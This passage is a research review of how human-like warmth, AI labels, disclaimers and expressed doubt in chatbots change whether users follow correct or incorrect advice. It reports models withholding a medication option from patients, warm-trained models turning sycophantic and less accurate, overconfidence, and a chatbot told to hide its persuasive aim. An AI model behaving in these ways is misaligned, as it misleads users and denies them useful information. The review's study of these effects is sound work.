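A chatbot that seems more human is not always more persuasive. Users who believe that a chatbot has a mind may believe that it can think, that it can feel, or both. People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent followed more of its advice about populations, while people who credited it with feelings tended to follow less.

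In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, by Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), 470 American adults watched either no video or a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. They then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. People who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos affected trust and general feelings about language models, but not beliefs about their mental capacities.

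In a follow-up with 604 people, Chen and colleagues also measured how much people relied on a language model's answers when looking up facts. People who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. The video hadn't changed what people believed about the models' minds, so it probably reduced reliance in some other way, perhaps by making people more watchful. Readers can spot an inconsistency without knowing the right answer, but the false claim about Ruth's tablets was consistent, so no one could have caught it that way.

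### A chatty assistant with false health information

*Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026) tested whether a conversational style makes people more likely to trust false information. The 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. One of the assistant's false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

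According to a Russian news report, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), the more conversational version of the assistant, called Aida, greeted people, made small talk, referred to details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter. The plainer version did none of these things. The researchers scripted both versions, and the false claims stayed on the screen for about eight seconds.

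People who used the chatty version of Aida found the false information more credible. Liao and Sundar explain this with the "negative machine heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. The chatty style made people less likely to assume this about Aida, and people who assumed it less trusted Aida more. According to Век, the style didn't make Aida seem more accurate or objective, so it seems to have removed a reason for doubt without making Aida seem more competent.

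Liao and Sundar randomly assigned the style, so it probably changed how mechanical Aida seemed. The evidence that seeming less mechanical increased trust is weaker, because they didn't randomly assign how mechanical Aida seemed, and people who trusted it for some other reason may also have rated it as less like a machine. The chatty version also combined several features, so we can't tell whether the greetings, the typing effect or the memory for details mattered most.

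The researchers also varied whether people could verify the information. One group couldn't, one saw only a cue, one had to click a button to check before going on, and one could choose whether to click. McVerry describes the cue as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, while Век describes it as a verification button that didn't work.

People who clicked to verify rated the information as less credible, but the cue alone made almost no difference. Of the 122 people who could choose whether to click, 61 did. They may already have been more sceptical, so the group that had to click provides better evidence that checking itself reduced belief.

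Every participant saw false information, so the study can't show whether the chatty style would have raised belief in true information just as much. It also can't show whether a verification button would reassure people about correct answers or make them suspicious of everything. Liao and Sundar measured trust and credibility but didn't ask anyone to choose a treatment, so finding the claim about ginger a little more credible doesn't mean a participant would refuse chemotherapy.

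### Do voice, pronouns and warmth change what people accept?

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, varied two cues separately in an experiment with 2,165 people. The system answered either in text alone or in text and speech, and it called itself either "I" or "the system". Adding speech made the system seem more human-like and made its information seem more accurate. The word "I" made the information seem more accurate and less risky in only one of the contexts tested, so removing it might have little effect.

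*Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of anthropomorphic design, cites studies in which first-person pronouns and emotional language raised credibility and lowered perceived risk. According to the review, human-like cues also raise expectations, so a single failure can make users angrier and less satisfied. That reaction might protect them from the chatbot's next mistake, but only if they noticed the failure.

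Younger adults seem more sceptical, but human-like cues still affect them. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* reports that Generation Z rated a system as less human-like, less trustworthy and less accurate than other generations did. However, there was no detectable difference between generations in the effect of voice and pronouns. Baby boomers were more likely to say they would check information about medication and health disorders, and Generation Z information about cooking.

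Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, compared warmth with competence more directly. In one half of the study, 58 people talked to a chatbot whose instructions made it more or less warm and more or less competent. Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised perceived human-likeness by 1.31 points on a scale from 1 to 7, while competence had no significant effect on it. The same change in competence raised trust by 2.31 points, compared with 0.60 for warmth.

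In the other half, 57 people used a chatbot that varied in two kinds of empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot seemed to understand what the user was feeling, but not when it seemed to share the feeling. Users may take understanding as a sign of ability and shared feeling only as a sign of care. The participants were mostly young adults around Los Angeles, and the study measured their ratings, not whether they accepted wrong answers.

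The experiment by Yazan and colleagues did measure that. Half of their 199 participants used a neutral chatbot, and half used a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. The researchers made the warm answers by rewriting the neutral ones, so the facts were the same. The table shows how the warm style changed the odds of each outcome. A value of 1 means no effect, and researchers conventionally treat a p-value below .05 as statistically significant.

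| Outcome | Odds with the warm chatbot, compared with the neutral one | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong | 2.1 times | .030 |
| Chose the chatbot's answer when it was right | 1.9 times | .057 |
| Chose the right answer when the chatbot was wrong | 0.7 times | .347 |
| Chose the right answer overall | 1.2 times | .225 |
| Opened an ordinary web page to check | 0.6 times | .502 |
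| Opened another AI source to check | 1.3 times | .751 |

Yazan and colleagues emphasise the first row because it suggests that warmth increases overreliance. Doubling the odds would raise a follow rate of 50% to about 67%. But the estimate for right answers is almost as large, and the two p-values fall just on either side of the conventional threshold, so these results don't show that warmth affects only wrong advice. Warmth more plausibly raises both follow rates by similar amounts, though even that is uncertain after so many comparisons.

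People followed more of the chatbot's wrong answers, but their accuracy on those questions did not clearly fall. Each question had four options, so some of the people who followed a wrong answer may otherwise have chosen a different wrong one. The experiment, with only 199 participants, could also have been too small to detect a real fall in accuracy or a modest effect on checking.

### Can friendliness make the answers worse?

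A friendly manner could also do harm by making wrong answers more common. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five language models, including GPT-4o, on the warmer replies, and asked the original and warm versions the same questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

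The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Training them to be warmer raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. Relative to each test's original error rate, the average increase was about 60%. The abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.

When asked whether coughing can prevent a heart attack, most models confirm that the idea is a hoax, but a warmer model may begin by calling coughing "an interesting response" (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026).

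When a user's message included a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. The gap was 11.9 points when the message expressed sadness, so people who are upset may get worse answers from a chatbot designed to comfort them. The gap narrowed to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

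Further training can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so the researchers concluded that warmth was probably responsible for the warm models' extra errors. Warm models also gave shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

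Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this conclusion. They argue that a model trained on warm replies should be compared with one trained on the same conversations in their original tone. They rebuilt the training data as a larger set of 15,870 conversations and trained two versions of each of three small models, one on the original replies and one on warm rewrites. The table compares the average rise in errors, in percentage points, on three tests that both teams used.

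| Test | Ibrahim and colleagues: warm replies | Shi and colleagues: warm replies | Shi and colleagues: original replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Shi and colleagues found that training without any change of tone lowered accuracy about as much as warm training did. They attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between the long conversations used in training and the mostly single-question tests. When they trained the models on examples closer to the tests, warm replies barely affected accuracy on these three tests.

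Both teams could be right about the models they studied. Shi and colleagues trained models with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and small models may be easier to damage. Ibrahim and colleagues trained larger models to be cold for comparison. But training a model to be direct and concise might improve its accuracy, so a cold model isn't a neutral comparison. Neither team trained a large model on the original replies, which would do most to settle the disagreement.

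Shi and colleagues' results also include some evidence against warmth. In a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the three models' honesty scores fell from 50% to 27%, 31% to 22% and 68% to 55% after warm training on the better-matched examples. But on the ChatGPT conversations, warm training left the models more honest than training on the original replies did, so this result depends on the data too.

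The sycophancy test is less informative because the models agreed with the user on about 94% to 96% of its questions before any training, so warmth could not make them much more sycophantic.

Telling a model to be warm can also change its answers, without further training. Ibrahim and colleagues found that such instructions had smaller and less consistent effects than training did. When Shi and colleagues used the same kind of instruction, one small model's score on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 22%, but its score on maths rose from 39% to 65%. They suggest that the detailed instructions happened to help it reason about maths.

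Studies also disagree about whether warm training makes models less safe. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) found that it made models easier to trick into producing harmful material, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.

If warmth makes a chatbot wrong more often and also makes people more likely to follow its wrong answers, the two effects multiply. Suppose a plain chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and people follow 5 of those 10. If warmth raises the number of wrong answers by 60%, to 16, and the share that people follow from 50% to 60%, people follow an average of 9.6 wrong answers. With only the increase in errors they would follow 8, and with only the higher follow rate they would follow 6. The 60% increase in errors comes from Ibrahim and colleagues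 and may not hold for newer models, and the follow rates are invented.

### Would a plainer chatbot do less harm?

Developers could remove an assistant's name, voice, sympathy and small talk. If Yazan and colleagues' estimates are right, people would then follow fewer of its answers, both right and wrong. This change would work much like a general warning, which helps overall only when mistakes are serious enough. The case for a plainer manner is stronger if it also makes the answers more accurate.

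Removing these features wouldn't stop people from seeing the chatbot as human-like. Yazan and colleagues' participants rated even the neutral chatbot at 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm one. Freire and colleagues argue that fluent language is itself a strong cue of humanness, because people normally hear it only from other people. They also argue that people may respond to a computer as if it had a mind even when they know it is a computer.

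A plainer chatbot would also lose some of the benefits of warmth. In Kadambi and colleagues' study, the warmest chatbot seemed about half a point more useful to people than the least warm one, and they felt closer to it. Clinical-style empathy helped the exercise coach motivate people. Someone in distress might leave a cold chatbot before it could advise them to get help. But Freire and colleagues list 21 concerns about anthropomorphism, grouped into risks to knowledge, emotions, human agency, moral norms and society, so a developer might remove human-like cues for reasons other than bad advice.

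No study described here measured whether removing these cues reduces harm. The closest measures are belief in false health claims and choices on factual questions worth ten pence each. The tests of warm training didn't involve users acting on the answers. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability* (2025) notes that research on making language models seem less human was scarce. It proposes showing users several answers to the same question so they can see how much the answers vary.

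An AI could also change its tone to suit the question. When Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm about everything, its general-knowledge score fell from 73% to 62%. When they instructed it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts, it did better on general knowledge than with any of their other instructions, and its maths score stayed within about a point of its score with a plain instruction.

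Many real questions mix the two, and distress can affect the answer even when a model hasn't been trained to be warmer. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, one unmodified model's score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering. The researchers also trained models to vary their tone, but they chose one tone for each set of questions, not for each message. A reply to Ruth would have needed two tones, because she felt ill and might have welcomed some sympathy, but she also needed a blunt warning about the tablets.

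## Do labels, disclaimers and reminders reduce the influence of bad advice?

Small print under the chatbot's answer could have told Ruth that AI makes mistakes. Such messages are cheap to add and don't change the product itself, and lawmakers increasingly require some of them. Four kinds of message are easy to confuse, but each is meant to change a different belief.

| Message | Belief it is meant to correct |
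|---|---|
| "This is an AI" | A person is replying |
| "This is not a professional" | The advice comes from someone with training and a licence |
| "This may be wrong" | The system hardly ever makes mistakes |
| "This particular answer is doubtful" | This answer is as reliable as the others |

Ruth already knew she was asking a chatbot, so the label "This is an AI" would have added nothing. "This is not a professional" addresses her mistake of thinking of the chatbot as something close to a doctor. "This may be wrong" applies to good answers as much as bad ones, so it couldn't have helped her decide which to doubt. A warning on a specific answer could have, but only if the system can detect when it is likely to be wrong.

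### Telling people that the adviser is an AI

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, ran an early test of labelling advice as coming from an AI. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, they asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for this and sometimes against. They then showed people one of its answers and a dilemma about a runaway trolley. In one version, the trolley would kill five people unless someone switched it onto a track where it would kill one. In the other, someone had to push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it.

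Participants' judgements moved towards the answer they had read, whether they were told it came from ChatGPT or from an unnamed moral adviser. In the bridge version of the trolley problem, the advice reversed the majority view. Yet 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without it. They can't all have been right, because the judgements they said they would have made also depended on which answer they had read.

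The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice. In the bridge version, ChatGPT's name may also have reduced the advice's influence a little (p = 0.054). So the experiment shows that advice can sway people who know it came from an AI, but not that knowing makes no difference. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, also found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as an expert's, though not on every kind of decision.

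Later studies estimated the effect of labels more precisely. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. On average, the arguments raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. People who knew that an AI had written the argument moved 0.1 points more than people who saw no label, with a margin of error of about 2 points. They moved 1 point less than people who thought a human expert had written it, though that difference could be due to chance.

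The label described the author as "an expert AI model", so it may have made the argument seem more authoritative while disclosing its source. But many readers did learn something new from it, since only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the argument.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a label in live conversation. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among people who saw an "AI-generated" notice before the chat and a banner throughout it. The researchers could rule out an effect of the label of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

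People had noticed the label, since 98% of those who saw it remembered it. But it wasn't new information to them, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 30% wrongly remembered one.

An AI label affects what people think of a source more clearly than whether they use its advice. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes a study in which people rated an adviser as less competent when they learned it was an AI, but were just as willing to use or share its advice. But in another experiment in the survey, people found arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), readers ranked comments with no stated source last, below those labelled as AI-written, which suggests that people want to know who wrote something even if knowing doesn't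 change what they conclude from it.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also showed a third group the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, the method it would use and an order to conceal its aim. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. People in this group also argued back more and had a lower opinion of the campaign behind the chatbot.

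This effect is large for a notice, but the notice works by making people suspicious of the chatbot's motives and may not change their opinion of its competence. In the investment experiment by Greubel and colleagues, disclosing a bank's interest in the choice made no difference. People may expect a bank to have an interest, whereas an instruction to hide the aim is harder to dismiss.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't test whether the disclosure reduced the influence of false claims more than that of sound ones. The disclosure's estimated effect went in the same direction on all 60 policies, which looks more like general resistance than better judgement. The disclosure also wouldn't have helped Ruth, because her chatbot had no hidden aim to disclose.

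A flattering chatbot is a harder case, because users may enjoy the behaviour that misleads them. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Participants saw either no banner or one of three: a statement that the chatbot was an AI and not human, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that warning plus a statement that such behaviour harms relationships and well-being. The table shows how each banner changed people's answers compared with no banner, in standard deviations.

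| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Warning about flattery | Warning plus its harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Both warnings about flattery significantly reduced trust, but no banner significantly changed people's belief that they were in the right or their willingness to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence, and may offer "a false sense of protection".

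The table supports a weaker conclusion, that the warnings may have slightly reduced the chatbot's influence. They lowered people's belief that they were in the right by almost as much as they lowered trust in the chatbot's performance (0.08 or 0.09 against 0.11), though only the drop in trust was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be worth detecting, and the margins of error for that belief reach 0.19 and 0.20, so the results don't rule out an effect of that size. The warnings didn't change how understood and cared for people felt, and that feeling may be a large part of why flattery works.

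### Do general warnings help people reject wrong answers?

Few experiments on general warnings report separately how often people follow right and wrong advice, but *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) does. In one of its comparisons, about 200 people answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o, which was randomly good or bad, and could then change their answer. For half of them, the advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem, because the system might not know the full context.

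The table covers only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. "Right" advice is advice that would have improved the person's answer.

| Task | Disclaimer | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | No | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Logic questions | Yes | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Jars, moved more than halfway to the advice | No | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
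| Jars, moved more than halfway to the advice | Yes | 74% | 53% | 21 points |
| Jars, adopted the advice almost completely | No | 47% | 32% | 15 points |
| Jars, adopted the advice almost completely | Yes | 39% | 21% | 18 points |

On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed fewer wrong answers and, if anything, more right ones than people who didn't see it. They also gained less confidence from following wrong advice than from following right advice, which wasn't true of the group without the disclaimer. This is the best result for a general warning in these studies, but it is based on two questions, and the improvement in people's ability to tell good advice from bad was only just statistically significant (p = .04). The two groups' final scores didn't differ significantly.

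On the jars, the disclaimer acted more like a general discouragement from following advice, right or wrong. The follow rate fell by 8 or 11 points for wrong advice and by 6 or 8 for right advice, though most of these changes could be due to chance. The drop for wrong advice was about 1.4 times the drop for right advice. The disclaimer would need a ratio of 1.9 to be worthwhile in the earlier example, where following wrong advice did ten times as much harm as ignoring right advice. If it did fifty times as much harm, the disclaimer would be well worth having.

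The two tasks may differ because thinking again can reveal a flaw in an argument but not the number of beans hidden in a jar. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, so thinking again was the only way to check the advice.

Even a warning that people have to acknowledge may have no effect. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 people saw paragraphs that an AI had written to express their views. Some first had to dismiss a pop-up, which in some cases warned that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. Without a warning, people edited 23% of the paragraphs and preferred the AI's version to their own 58% of the time. None of the warnings changed either figure significantly. But these people could judge whether the paragraph matched their opinion, so they needed a warning less than someone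 asking about a drug dose would.

### Why a constant warning wears off

People stop noticing warnings that are usually unnecessary. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and every answer carries a warning, 19 of every 20 warnings come with a correct answer, and users learn that they can usually ignore them without harm. Bo and colleagues call this alarm fatigue and suggest that a fixed disclaimer may work best for new or occasional users. Their experiment lasted about ten minutes, so it couldn't show whether the benefit on the logic questions would last through a month of use.

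*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a survey in which most respondents already knew that AI makes mistakes. They disliked vague phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred wording that suggested an action, such as "double-check for accuracy". People may not follow the wording they prefer, but there is good reason to expect wording that suggests an action to work better. A message that is identical on every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong, so it can help people tell good advice from bad only by getting them to check. In Liao and Sundar's experiment with false health claims, having to click to verify reduced belief in the claims, while a warning cue alone had almost no effect.

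### How often do chatbots still give medical disclaimers?

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to language models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted only explicit statements that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice, not suggestions to see a doctor. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. Across all years, the share was 2.5% for questions about medication safety and drug interactions, the kind Ruth asked.

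The decline hasn't been uniform. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) asked 41 models what they would recommend in 19 mental-health cases and analysed 35,055 replies. About 11% of replies included a statement that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified, compared with 21% when the question was about medication. Twenty-one models gave such a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their replies, but Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one in 91%.

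These two sets of figures can't be combined to show a trend. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 81% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers about mental health, while Flathers and colleagues found them in 12% of the same model's replies to patients and 24% of its replies to people asking on behalf of a relative. The rate evidently depends heavily on how researchers word the questions and what they count as a disclaimer.

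Advice to see a professional is far more common. Using software, Flathers and colleagues found it in 85% of replies overall and 95% of replies to patients and relatives, though human coders were stricter than the software. Unlike "I am not a doctor", such advice gives the user something to do. But users may learn to skip it too if it appears in nearly every answer.

Models can also be cautious by leaving things out. In replies to an open question about binge-eating disorder, they recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only medicine approved for it in the United States, 92% of the time when the person asking appeared to be a clinician and 18% of the time when the person appeared to be a patient. Leaving it out may prevent some misuse, but it also keeps a useful option from people who don't know to ask about it.

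Sharma and colleagues argue that every medically related answer should carry a disclaimer adapted to how serious the question is. But neither audit measured what users did, and the experiments on fixed warnings give little reason to think that restoring disclaimers to their 2022 rate would prevent many injuries. Varying disclaimers with the risk is a more promising suggestion than putting one on every answer.

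### Reminding people that a companion isn't human

Some people use chatbots as friends or partners, and some laws require these chatbots to regularly remind users that they aren't talking to a person. In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in an opinion paper that these reminders may not work and could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their reasoning.

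Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that users become attached to chatbots even though they already know chatbots have no feelings, so the reminders that lawmakers hope will weaken this attachment may not work. Some users confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or tell their classmates, and confiding strengthens attachment. A reminder could bring these users closer to the chatbot. It could also hurt lonely users whose one source of support isn't a person. The researchers fear that in the most extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

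There is fairly good evidence that knowing a chatbot is artificial doesn't prevent attachment to it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) studied teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots and found that users who knew the AI was artificial still felt guilt, obligation or grief. *The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) argues, as Freire and colleagues do, that fluent language can produce this kind of response whatever people believe about its source. Macrine traces the response to human evolution, during which only living creatures could hold a responsive exchange. If she is right, a reminder corrects a belief that isn't causing the reaction. Her account is a hypothesis, though, and she recommends changing the design of chatbots instead of educating users.

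The evidence that reminders cause distress is much weaker. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite research in which people who get support from a chatbot are also sad that it isn't human, and the final message of one young person who died. Neither shows that a reminder harmed anyone. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a permanent "AI, not human" banner had no detectable effect on how understood and cared for people felt, but they had only one short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. In the loneliness experiment described earlier, people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot they knew was an AI, but they weren't in a long relationship with it and no reminders interrupted them.

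*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) suggests that repeated reminders might also reduce whatever good a companion does. Researchers could test these effects by randomly assigning regular users to different reminder schedules and measuring their distress, their attachment and which advice they follow. Until someone does, it is reasonable to doubt that reminders help much, but it is too early to call them dangerous. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves accept that reminders may be useful in some conversations and suggest finding out when to pause them.

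### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to design them so that users know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out how to comply. The Act makes an exception where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably informed person, but according to the law firm William Fry, the Commission interprets this exception narrowly in the guidelines. Companies must give the notice clearly and no later than the first interaction, according to Stephenson Harwood, another law firm. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

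This duty requires disclosure that an AI is replying, not of how good its answers are. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) describes the duty's aim as helping people recognise AI and reducing the risk of deception and manipulation. The persuasion experiments give little reason to expect the notice to reduce the influence of a chatbot's arguments. It could still help someone who would otherwise mistake an AI voice on the telephone for a person.

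Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. Since January 2026, California has required companies to tell users that a companion chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one. If companies know that a user is a minor, they must also repeat the reminder at least every three hours and suggest taking a break.

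Other state laws deal with false credentials. Since January 2026, California has barred AI companies from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Nevada has prohibited companies since July 2025 from claiming that their AI can provide mental-health care. Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned AI from providing therapy.

These bans address perceived competence more directly than a notice that the adviser is an AI. In the research on human speakers, expertise had the most influence on people who knew little about a subject, so a chatbot that falsely claims to be a psychiatrist could do real damage. But a fluent answer can make a chatbot seem competent even without a false title, as it did for Ruth, who had not been told that her chatbot was a doctor.

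### What developers tell their models to say about themselves

AI companies also write rules for how their models describe their own abilities. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, and it should express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Unnecessary warnings and disclaimers count as a fault.

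The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, gave similar guidance. Models were to express uncertainty when it could affect what the user does, and to take particular care when a mistake could be serious. On medical, legal and financial questions, they were to be open about their limits and keep any disclaimer short. OpenAI also discouraged needless reminders that the model is an AI.

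Recent models from both companies behave much as these rules would suggest. In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, Claude models gave a not-a-doctor disclaimer in at most 5% of replies to any type of user, and OpenAI's models from GPT-5 onwards did so in at most 1%. Yet all of these models advised patients and relatives to see a professional in at least 86% of replies.

Both companies are in effect replacing a warning on every answer with warnings only on the answers that need them. That avoids alarm fatigue, but users then depend on the model to detect its own mistakes. A chatbot that was confidently wrong about Ruth's tablets would have given her no warning.

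## What helps users trust good advice and reject bad advice?

Developers could have a chatbot express doubt only about its less reliable answers, or withhold those answers, instead of putting the same warning on every answer. They could also make users think before seeing the advice, or give them explanations and sources to check.

In the example of 200 questions, the adviser gets 190 right and 10 wrong, and the user follows 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Suppose one method makes the user ten percentage points less likely to follow any answer, while another does so only for wrong answers. The table shows the total loss, where each rejected right answer counts as 1.

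| Method | Loss if following a wrong answer costs 10 | Loss if following a wrong answer costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 419 |
| Follow rates on right and wrong advice both fall by ten points | 108 | 388 |
| Only the follow rate on wrong advice falls by ten points | 89 | 369 |

Both methods save the user from one wrong answer. General suspicion also makes the user reject 19 additional right answers, so it does more harm than good when mistakes are fairly mild. The selective method helps no matter how serious the mistakes are.

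### When a chatbot expresses doubt

How sure an answer sounds strongly affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time. The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase.

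In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues found that people followed fewer wrong answers to medical questions, and got more questions right, when a language model expressed doubt in the first person. An impersonal phrase such as "there is uncertainty" worked less well.

Showing uncertainty with numbers or highlighting has done worse. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 American graduates eight hard medical questions with answers from a small version of GPT-4o, half of which were wrong. Some people saw only the answers, while others also saw the model's uncertainty as one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the doubtful words. Discrimination is in percentage points.

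| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 | 65.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people more accurate or better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The shading made them follow more advice, both right and wrong. The single score may even have made them worse at telling the two apart, though that could be chance.

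The step-by-step scores also discouraged checking. People who saw them opened the links provided on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw only the answer, and they searched the web less. They may have felt that the answer had already been checked.

Interviews with eight chatbot users in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) support that explanation. When asked what a confidence score means, some users said it was the chance that the answer was right, and others said it was the share of the answer that was accurate or how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had verified the answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that".

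Warren and colleagues then showed each of 5,151 Americans one chatbot answer about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The wrong version of the labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams twice a day instead of 100. Many answers came with a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

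On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The signs of confidence affected ratings of right and wrong answers about equally, as expected, since they were unrelated to whether an answer was right. People also rated right answers about 0.15 points above wrong ones. If low confidence had appeared only on wrong answers, the two effects together would have put right answers about 0.3 points above wrong ones, which is still a small gap. The study measured opinions of a screenshot, so the effect on what people do could be larger or smaller.

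### Does the model know when it is wrong?

A model's expressed doubt can help users tell good advice from bad only if the model doubts its wrong answers more than its right ones. Suppose a model flags 8 of its 10 wrong answers and 19 of its 190 right ones as doubtful, and a flag halves the chance that a user follows an answer. The share of wrong answers that users follow falls from 80% to 48%, while the share of right answers they follow falls only from 90% to 85.5%. If the model is overconfident and flags just one of its 10 wrong answers, users who react to flags in the same way still follow 76% of the wrong answers. The flags then slightly reduce how often users follow any advice, right or wrong.

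Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well users can judge a language model's confidence in its answers. The researchers defined confidence using the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. They then showed people the model's answer and explanation, without the probabilities, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

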